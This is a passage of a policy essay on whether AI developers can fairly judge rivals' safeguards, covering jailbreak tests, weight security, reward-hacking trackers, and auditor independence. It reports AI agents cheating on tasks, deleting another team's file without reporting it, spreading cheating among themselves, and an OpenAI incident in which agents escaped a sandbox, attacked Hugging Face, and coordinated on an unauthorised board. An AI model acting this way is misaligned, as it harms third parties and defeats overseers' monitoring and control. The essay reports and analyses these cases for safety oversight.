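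This asymmetry helps a developer trying to prove a rival's weakness, since it needs only successful attacks. But it must attack its own model just as hard, and it may be unintentionally biased when it does. A developer has usually fixed the weaknesses it knows about, so its own collection of attacks will make its own model look safer. Third-party tests avoid this problem if the tester keeps the questions private, as Gray Swan does.

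Even then, the developer has to decide how large a difference matters. In Gray Swan's tests, single attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Neon is about twice as easy to break by this measure, but both models resisted more than 93% of attempts. Section 4.3 doesn't specify whether protections that differ by this much are still "comparable".

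Any such result also needs a date, because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. For this reason, SecureBio regularly runs 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most results were flat between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model suddenly went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. That change made the model more useful and not necessarily less safe. But a rival could also tighten or loosen its filters overnight, and a trigger finding based on last month's test would not reflect the change.

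### Why open-weight models are a special case

Most misuse safeguards stop working once a developer releases a model's weights. Users can train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Classifiers run outside the model, so a user who downloads it can leave them out. The developer can't monitor or vet people who run the model on their own computers. It also can't fix a mistake, because copies of the old version stay in circulation.

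Leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects a model for longer, because an attacker then has to teach the model what it never learned. But this works by making the model less capable, so a developer should count it when judging whether the rival's model has crossed the threshold. Counting it as a safeguard too would credit the rival twice.

An open-weight model above the threshold will therefore almost certainly have weak protection against misuse, and a developer hardly needs a jailbreak test to establish this. Testers have begun to take this into account. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) rates models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The company tests closed models through their makers' own services, including any filters, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This reflects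 what a determined attacker would face, but it is a poor guide to how careful the maker was, since a company may run excellent filters on its own hosted version that the rating doesn't count.

Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, writes that open models are widely regarded as three to six months behind the best closed ones. If that holds, an open-weight model will cross most thresholds within months of the first closed model. From then on, a developer relying on a competitor clause could nearly always point to a comparable system without comparable safeguards, and only the assessment of overall risk would limit how far it could lower its own safeguards.

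### Security against theft

Outsiders can see only a company's published security policies, certificates from auditors, rewards for people who report flaws, and any breach that becomes public. The informative tests are attacks on the company's own systems, which require its permission. There is no public ranking of AI companies based on such tests.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, provides a common vocabulary of five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a company could probably stop.

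| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
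| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Google DeepMind has used these levels in its safety framework to recommend how well to secure a model at each threshold. With them, an observer can state a comparison precisely, for example that one company meets SL3 and another only SL2, but still has to establish that it is true.

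A company that claims to have reached SL3 is predicting that ten experts with a million dollars would probably fail to steal its model. It can list its measures, such as restricting who can copy the weights, but a list doesn't prove the prediction. RAND identified 38 distinct ways to steal a model, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and an attacker needs only one that works. The company may also have installed a measure on most of its servers but not all. An auditor who confirms that the measures exist would make the claim more credible, but a realistic attack by skilled testers would be better evidence.

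A clean record is even weaker evidence. A thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so the victim may never notice, and a company that does notice may not disclose it. It is also possible that no capable attacker has tried. In a hypothetical example, a well-secured company has a 2% chance of a theft each year, a badly secured one has a 20% chance, and the public hears of one theft in four. The chance of a year without any publicly known theft is then 99.5% for the first company and 95% for the second. Someone who initially thought a company was equally likely to be either would, after a clean year, be only 51% confident that it was well secured.

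A known theft doesn't establish a company's level either, because it shows only that the company failed to stop one particular attacker. If that attacker was a state agency that spent two years on the operation, the company might still meet SL3 or even SL4. To infer the company's level from a breach, an outsider would need to know who did it and how much effort it took, and even victims often don't know this.

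Of the three kinds of safeguard, security is therefore the hardest for a developer to assess reliably without the rival's help. Poor security also adds to the risk of misuse by outsiders only if someone steals the model, so a developer that based its finding on a rival's poor security would have to estimate the probability of theft as well as the quality of the security.

### Protection against harmful behaviour by the model

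To test a model for harmful behaviour, testers put it in a situation where it could lie, cheat or overstep its instructions, and record what it does. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests of this kind on the other's publicly released models, and they published the results at the same time. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its own models so that they would not interfere with the tests.

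OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 against four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The results favour neither company overall. Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly on a test of keeping a password secret from users who tried to extract it. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On tests of scheming, in which a model might deceive people to reach a goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Opus 4 did worse when allowed to reason first.

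In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's models also differed from one another more than a comparison of companies would suggest. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company found a model that appeared seriously misaligned, meaning one whose aims conflict badly with its makers' intentions.

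OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, and its reasons apply to any developer that tests a rival. It knew its own models far better than Anthropic's. In one group of tests, it reused prompts that people had found by attacking particular models, and the other models might have had different weaknesses. The automatic grader also made mistakes. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models did as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for those mistakes, so a developer relying on the raw score could have recorded a weakness that didn't exist.

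The exercise is a good precedent because both companies agreed to it, but needing that agreement limits its use, since the companies most likely to feature in a trigger finding are the least likely to lower their filters for a competitor. Both companies had also relaxed their outer safeguards, so the results reflect how they trained their models rather than how well they protected the products they sold.

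#### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, doesn't depend on cooperation between rivals. Its test of reward hacking measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

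| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between Astra and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be chance, but smaller gaps are less certain. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may not be real. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer can't judge a company by testing one of its models. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads.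 Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest that covers them, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Other studies of cheating give very different figures. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found it in 0.3% of the records from a similar test. Part of the gap arises because NIST's figure covers all records, while Kouremetis's covers only successes. The cheating rate also depended on the instructions, falling from 33.0% to 8.5% when Kouremetis listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, although four models cheated more. Equal conditions are therefore as important in comparing cheating rates as in comparing capabilities.

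Testers also disagree about what counts as cheating. They usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, but Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect whether an agent used one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models in a UK government test cheated, so proof that a rival's model sometimes cheats would not alone distinguish it from its peers.

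Most tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in large groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that rarely cheats in single-agent tests could therefore cheat much more when its maker runs it in groups.

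The main limitation of these tests is that they measure only how the model tends to behave. Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards against misbehaviour also include whether the company monitors its agents, limits their access and can stop them in time. A company that closely monitors a model that sometimes misbehaves may be safer than one that leaves a well-behaved model unmonitored. Outsiders usually learn about these measures only when they fail.

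### Grok 4 as a test case

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. It presented the model as one of the most capable in the world and published scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. It did not publish a system card. Its safety framework was still a draft from February, and xAI had missed its own deadline for finishing it. For a developer with a competitor clause, this looked like a very strong rival with no visible protections.

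A trigger finding on that day would have been unsound. Grok 4's high scores in mathematics and science made it plausible that it could help with a biological weapon, but nobody outside xAI had published a test of that. The missing system card was weak evidence about safeguards, because more established companies had also released models without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before its model card, and OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1.

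Within about a week of Grok 4's release, employees of two competitors publicly criticised xAI. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called its handling of safety completely irresponsible. Samuel Marks of Anthropic said it was reckless to release the model without documentation of safety tests. Barak also pointed out that the model gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and methods of suicide. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, though it had not shared the results.

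By then, a developer had better evidence about one safeguard, Grok 4's refusals. Anyone could ask the model the same questions and see whether it answered, so it mattered little that the complaint came from a competitor. A careful developer could have concluded that the refusals were weak. But the model's answers about chemical weapons didn't prove that it had crossed a capability threshold, because they could have been false or available in a library book. Hendrycks's reply also showed the danger of assuming that tests weren't run because documents were missing. A finding in mid-July that the trigger had been met would still have been unsound, mainly for lack of evidence on capability.

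On August 20, xAI published a model card and a new version of its framework. The card reported that Grok 4 had scored far above human experts on a test of troubleshooting in virology, which made the evidence of its capability much stronger. But xAI also described filters that blocked requests about biological and chemical weapons, which weakened the evidence that safeguards were lacking. The card can't establish which filters were running on the day of release, but if the developer was making a decision in August, it had to judge the protections in place at that time.

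Even then, the developer could not have made a sound finding from the documents alone. It would have had to test the filters, attack its own model equally hard, and learn something about xAI's account monitoring and security. The public evidence never supported, at any one time in those six weeks, both the claim that Grok 4 was comparable and the claim that it lacked comparable safeguards. Grok 4 looked unprotected before the evidence showed how capable it was, and by the time its capability was clear, xAI claimed to have protections.

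FAR.AI's test a year later was a much better basis for judging xAI, because it compared Grok 4.5 with other companies' models under the same conditions. But it can't justify a finding about Grok 4 in hindsight, since xAI may have changed its safeguards several times in between.

### How OpenAI misjudged its own protections

A comparison can also go wrong because a developer overrates its own safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing unreleased models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The AI agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed computer environment without internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Perrigo, OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days.

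Hugging Face reported the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its agents were behind it, according to Faisal. At first, the attack seemed to be the work of one or two agents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an independent investigation by METR later found that about 700 had taken part over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, looking for ways to beat the test.

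OpenAI also changed its view of the break-in, which it first treated mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that a highly capable research model, used only internally, was mainly responsible, and that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. If OpenAI needed weeks of access to its own records to work this out, a rival reading the first news reports could hardly have classified the failure correctly.

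OpenAI had monitoring technology but wasn't running it on the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Pachocki explained the company had underestimated what the model could do. According to the same article, OpenAI had also let the evaluation continue after seeing models escape their sandbox in late May.

OpenAI decided which models to monitor partly by how capable it thought they were, so underrating the model also left it without a safeguard. The same can happen at any company that matches protections to estimated danger. Such a company is most likely to lack safeguards on a model that proves more capable than it expected, which is also where it needs them most.

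If OpenAI had compared its safeguards with a rival's in June 2026, it could truthfully have listed monitoring among its own and faulted the rival for having none, even though neither company would have been monitoring its most worrying model. Section 4.3 makes this error easier because it compares the rival's safeguards with those OpenAI has "committed to" rather than those it has in operation. A fair comparison would require records of which safeguards were running on which OpenAI models at the time.

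OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The new system samples every token a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. In October 2026, METR published a review that found gaps in how OpenAI was monitoring its internal agents in July.

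## The developer as judge, and the reviewers it invites

OpenAI failed to monitor its most worrying model even though it had full access to its own records. To make a trigger finding, its leaders would have to judge a rival's system with much less information, and the company would benefit if they found that system poorly protected.

### Who would make the finding

Section 4.3 doesn't name anyone to confirm the facts about a competitor, so the decision would presumably follow the framework's usual process. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or someone they designate decides. That person can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair.

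The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. But leadership doesn't need the committee's approval in advance, so a trigger finding could take effect before any committee member had examined it.

Anthropic leaves ordinary decisions to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They approve each risk report, decide whether the company can go ahead, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint members of its board. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

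This is a stronger check than OpenAI's, because people outside management have to agree. But the policy doesn't define a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret it. If the officer regards a competitor's weak safeguards as a minor supporting argument, the two executives can approve the report alone.

OpenAI has also reorganised the staff who would prepare its evidence, though the extent of the change is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that, at the end of July 2026, OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

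In both accounts, different senior staff handle different subjects. That could suit section 4.3, which treats each capability area separately, but Constantin argues that no single team now has the whole picture. Under version 2 of the framework, the advisory group still makes the recommendation and leadership makes the decision.

### Why the judgement may lean one way

A finding that a rival's system is comparable and lacks comparable safeguards could save the developer a lot of money, since safeguards such as monitoring are expensive. If that finding is wrong, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. If the developer wrongly decides that the rival is well protected, the developer itself pays for safeguards it could have relaxed. It therefore has reason to look harder for weaknesses in the rival's safeguards than for strengths.

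The developer also chooses the evidence. Suppose it could compare safeguards using five tests, each with an independent 20% chance of wrongly making the rival look weaker. If it picks one test in advance, the chance of a misleading result is 20%. If it runs all five and relies on the one that makes the rival look worst, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even if it falsifies nothing.

A developer can also favour itself by choosing how hard to investigate its competitors. Anthropic's promises to delay development depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors and don't bind the company if it never finds any, so a self-interested company would investigate too little. Under OpenAI's clause, the safeguards stay in place if evidence is missing, so a self-interested company would investigate too eagerly.

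### Experiments on self-serving judgement

Babcock and Loewenstein review experiments on this kind of bias in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). In one, 94 pairs of students read the same papers from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Before negotiating, each privately predicted how much a real judge had awarded after reading the same papers, and earned a bonus if the prediction was close.

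| When students learned which side they were on | How much more the motorcyclist's side expected the judge to award | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the papers | $18,555 | 28% |
| After reading the papers | $6,936 | 6% |

The papers and the bonus were the same for everyone, so the students who knew their side in advance must have read the evidence differently. A developer comparing itself with a rival always knows its side in advance.

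In later experiments, warning students about the bias did not reduce it, because they expected it to affect their opponents but not themselves. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the gap from about $21,800 to $4,700 and the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. A developer could similarly require its staff to write the best case that a rival has good safeguards before they reach a conclusion.

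Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague also asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania to name the districts most like their own, which negotiators use as a benchmark for pay. The districts the unions named paid teachers an average of $711 (about 2.4%) more a year than those the boards named. Where the districts on the union's list paid $1,000 more than those on the board's, a strike was about 49% more likely than where the two groups paid the same. Neither side had to be dishonest, since many districts resemble each other in some way, and a developer has similar freedom in deciding what counts as "comparable safeguards".

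Professionals show the bias too, and they are more like a company's safety team than students playing a part for a small bonus are. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The effect was stronger on a rating scale that required more personal judgement, which suggests that a developer would be less biased if it used fixed tests with a pass mark set in advance.

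Developers also work in teams, whose members can correct each other. But discussion may not remove a bias that colleagues have in common, since they work for the same company and often own stock in it. The research makes a bias in the developer's favour likely, but its size is unknown because no known experiment has tested how AI developers judge rivals.

### The case for letting developers judge

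Developers are the best testers of these models. Few outside organizations could have repeated OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, which relied on the company's own training methods. Developers also see thousands of real attempts at misuse, so they know which safeguards work in practice.

Developers have also made judgements about themselves that went against their own interests. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical although this slowed its own research, and Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections before it knew whether the model needed them. Both companies were in doubt, and a company that cared only about speed would have chosen the less restrictive option.

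If a developer makes a finding public, others can contradict it. A rival accused of having no safeguards would know what safeguards it had and have a strong reason to correct the claim, as xAI's adviser did when critics attacked the release of Grok 4. Employees can also object. OpenAI lets its staff request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and Anthropic gives at least 200 employees its unredacted risk reports.

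Outside reviewers can be slow. METR's latest assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. At the pace METR estimates, the length of task AI agents can complete grows by about 60% in that time. Outsiders may also know less before they get access. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team found AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress more than they had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, of METR's staff, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5.

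These are good reasons for developers to do most of the testing, but weaker reasons for letting them draw the conclusion. A rival's denial is also self-interested, and the rival may not want to publish the security details that would prove it. The correction could also come too late, because section 4.3 sets no deadline for announcing an adjustment. If a developer's testers gave their results to someone with no stake in the answer, that would remove some of the bias while still using their expertise.

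### When a developer has to invite reviewers

OpenAI's framework never requires the company to seek outside review. It provides for outside testing of a model's capabilities or safeguards if the company thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to get an independent expert opinion. Section 4.3 adds no requirement for outside review of a finding that a competitor's system is comparable and lacks comparable safeguards.

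Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report if the report meets both of these conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
- The public version leaves out so much important information that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully assess the company's conclusions.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of any report, in public or in private. Relying on a competitor's weak safeguards does not by itself make a review compulsory. If Anthropic had a model that could help with biological weapons but fell short of the threshold for AI research, it could cite those safeguards to justify going ahead, and no outsider would have to check the argument unless the trust asked.

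Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers are fairly strict. Reviewers must have experience testing dangerous capabilities. Neither their organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have family or romantic relationships with its staff. Anthropic also rules out teams whose success depends entirely on continued work for it and similar companies. The trust must approve the choice.

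Reviewers assess Anthropic's reasoning and say whether its public redactions are reasonable. They receive the report, with almost no redactions, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The board may therefore approve a report before the reviewers have finished. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews completed first and may later require this.

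Anthropic now invites more review than its policy requires. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

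### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most extensive review so far, published on November 5, 2026, is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage that Mowshowitz quotes. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

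METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not hold for messier work.

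Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions are meant to keep the evidence from the same companies that might want to compare themselves with Anthropic.

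Anthropic has redacted earlier reports too. METR (2025) reviewed one on sabotage risks and judged the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic had written that report itself, whereas the passages it cut in November 2026 were from the reviewer's report.

#### Whether METR is independent enough

Since most of the evidence is secret, a reader has to decide how far to trust METR. METR gets most of its money from donations. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies. It also depends on them for access, and a company can decline to invite it back.

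METR has nevertheless criticized its host, Anthropic. In May 2026, it found that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The section relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of AI, which METR considered poor evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed.

For its first review of the section, METR had a version of the report that included five passages not in the public one, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For the update, Anthropic also shared an unpublished document that included the survey's questions and an internal review of the report. Anthropic then invited METR back and gave it more access.

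The two also disagreed about Anthropic's next risk report, published in August. In it, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the unredacted version. Its central estimate was just under double, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above double plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

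The public sentence was defensible, but it was firmer than the private analysis, and it placed Anthropic on the more convenient side of the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

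This threshold also helps determine when external review is required, so a company that judges itself to be just below it avoids the duty to have an outsider check that judgement. Anthropic invited METR anyway, but a less willing company with the same rule might not.

### Why access to one company can't settle a comparison

Suppose an outside reviewer rates two companies' safeguards on the same scale, with a typical error of 10 points for each. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference between the two ratings is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. Full access to one company might cut the error in its rating to 1 point, but the error in the difference would still be √(1² + 10²), or about 10 points, mostly because of the error in the other company's rating.

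A developer making a trigger finding already knows its own side of the comparison fairly well, and it would learn almost nothing about the rival from a review of its own records. Such a review could still help the public check that the developer's safeguards are as strong as it claims. Section 4.3 requires OpenAI to support that claim with evidence.

METR ran into this problem in its work on Anthropic. It found a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's capability index, which fell to 1.4-fold when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The two have different implications for how Anthropic compares with its rivals, and METR could need similar access to the other companies to choose between them.

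METR has come closest to assessing two companies in the same way with its tests of their internal monitoring, both listed in METR's *Updates*. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and METR published the results in March 2026. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring, and METR published those results in October. Both tests found new weaknesses, but they don't show which company was better protected, because the testers, the systems tested and the dates differed.

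A fair comparison would need the same reviewers to apply the same tests to both companies at about the same time. METR (2025) has planned something similar, with regular assessments of each company that it would combine into a public assessment of the whole industry. These assessments would cover the risk of losing control of AI but not misuse or theft, and they depend on the companies agreeing to take part.

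Even a reviewer with access to both companies might not be able to publish a ranking. Explaining why one company's safeguards were weaker might require revealing that company's secrets, which the company could redact. The reviewer would also become an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

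### Who appoints and pays the auditor

The best experimental evidence on the incentives of invited reviewers comes from pollution control in India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the state of Gujarat, the law required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years:

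- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors therefore passed 93 of every 100 plants when only 41 met the limit, so more than half of the passes were wrong. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

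Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came largely from the incentives rather than from choosing more honest auditors.

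The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of who appointed the auditors from the effects of the fee and the repeat measurements. The size of the improvement also may not carry over to AI. A pollution reading has a true value that another engineer can measure, while a judgement about a company's safeguards often doesn't. METR also publishes under its own name and has openly disagreed with Anthropic, so it has more to lose from a false report than an auditor whose work few people read.

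METR refuses payment, which removes one of the incentives that distorted the audits in Gujarat, but Anthropic still chooses whom to invite. The trust's power to approve reviewers helps, though the trust can't make Anthropic propose a more critical one. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent check. A central fund that paid reviewers and assigned them to companies would be closer to the reform tested in Gujarat, but few organisations have the skills and security to do the work, so the fund would have few reviewers to assign at random.

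Repeat measurements would be easier to copy. Before a developer acted on a trigger finding, a second team could rerun a random sample of its tests without knowing the original results or which company had asked. This would work for refusals and filters on released models, but not for internal monitoring or protection against theft, because the rival would have to let the team in. The law required the plants in Gujarat to admit their auditors, but an AI developer can't force a competitor to do the same.

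## Government testing institutes as neutral judges

An AI developer can't make a rival open its doors, but a government might be able to. The UK, the US and the EU each have a public body that examines advanced models, and these bodies already receive models or safety reports from companies that compete with each other. To decide whether one company's system is comparable to another's and lacks comparable safeguards, a neutral judge would need:

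- access to both systems, including unreleased versions
- the same tests, run under the same conditions
- knowledge of each company's account monitoring and security, which no test of the model reveals
- independence from both companies, and from any government that wants one of them to win
- authority to publish the comparison, or at least to answer the developer that asked for it

No institute currently meets all of these requirements.

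| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it demand access? | No | No | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| What it sees before release | Models, by agreement | Models, by agreement with at least five developers | Safety reports, from companies that signed the EU's code |
| Comparisons it has published | Cyber abilities of named models; safeguards mostly without names | Named Chinese models against named US models | None known |
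| Main doubt about its neutrality | Needs the companies' goodwill | Has a mandate to promote US industry | Regulates mostly foreign companies |

### CAISI's access and independence

CAISI belongs to the US standards agency NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and again in 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The newest name reflects President Trump's campaign to rename AI "super intelligence", as Hendrix (2026) explains in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

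The institute can't require companies to submit their models, but it has persuaded several competitors to do so. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, which it has renegotiated to suit the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

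Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. This removes one of the worst problems with testing a rival's model through a paid account, which is that refusals hide what the model can do. CAISI is therefore well placed to compare the capabilities of American companies' models.

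The institute's independence is more doubtful. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include testing American and "adversary" systems for cyber, biological and chemical risks, representing US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and helping secure American dominance of international standards. A Chinese company would therefore have good reason to question the institute's verdict.

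An American company might also question the institute's neutrality. In April 2026 the administration reportedly pushed out the institute's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that many people attributed Burns's removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If they are right, the institute would struggle to convince anyone that its judgement of Anthropic was neutral, whichever way it went.

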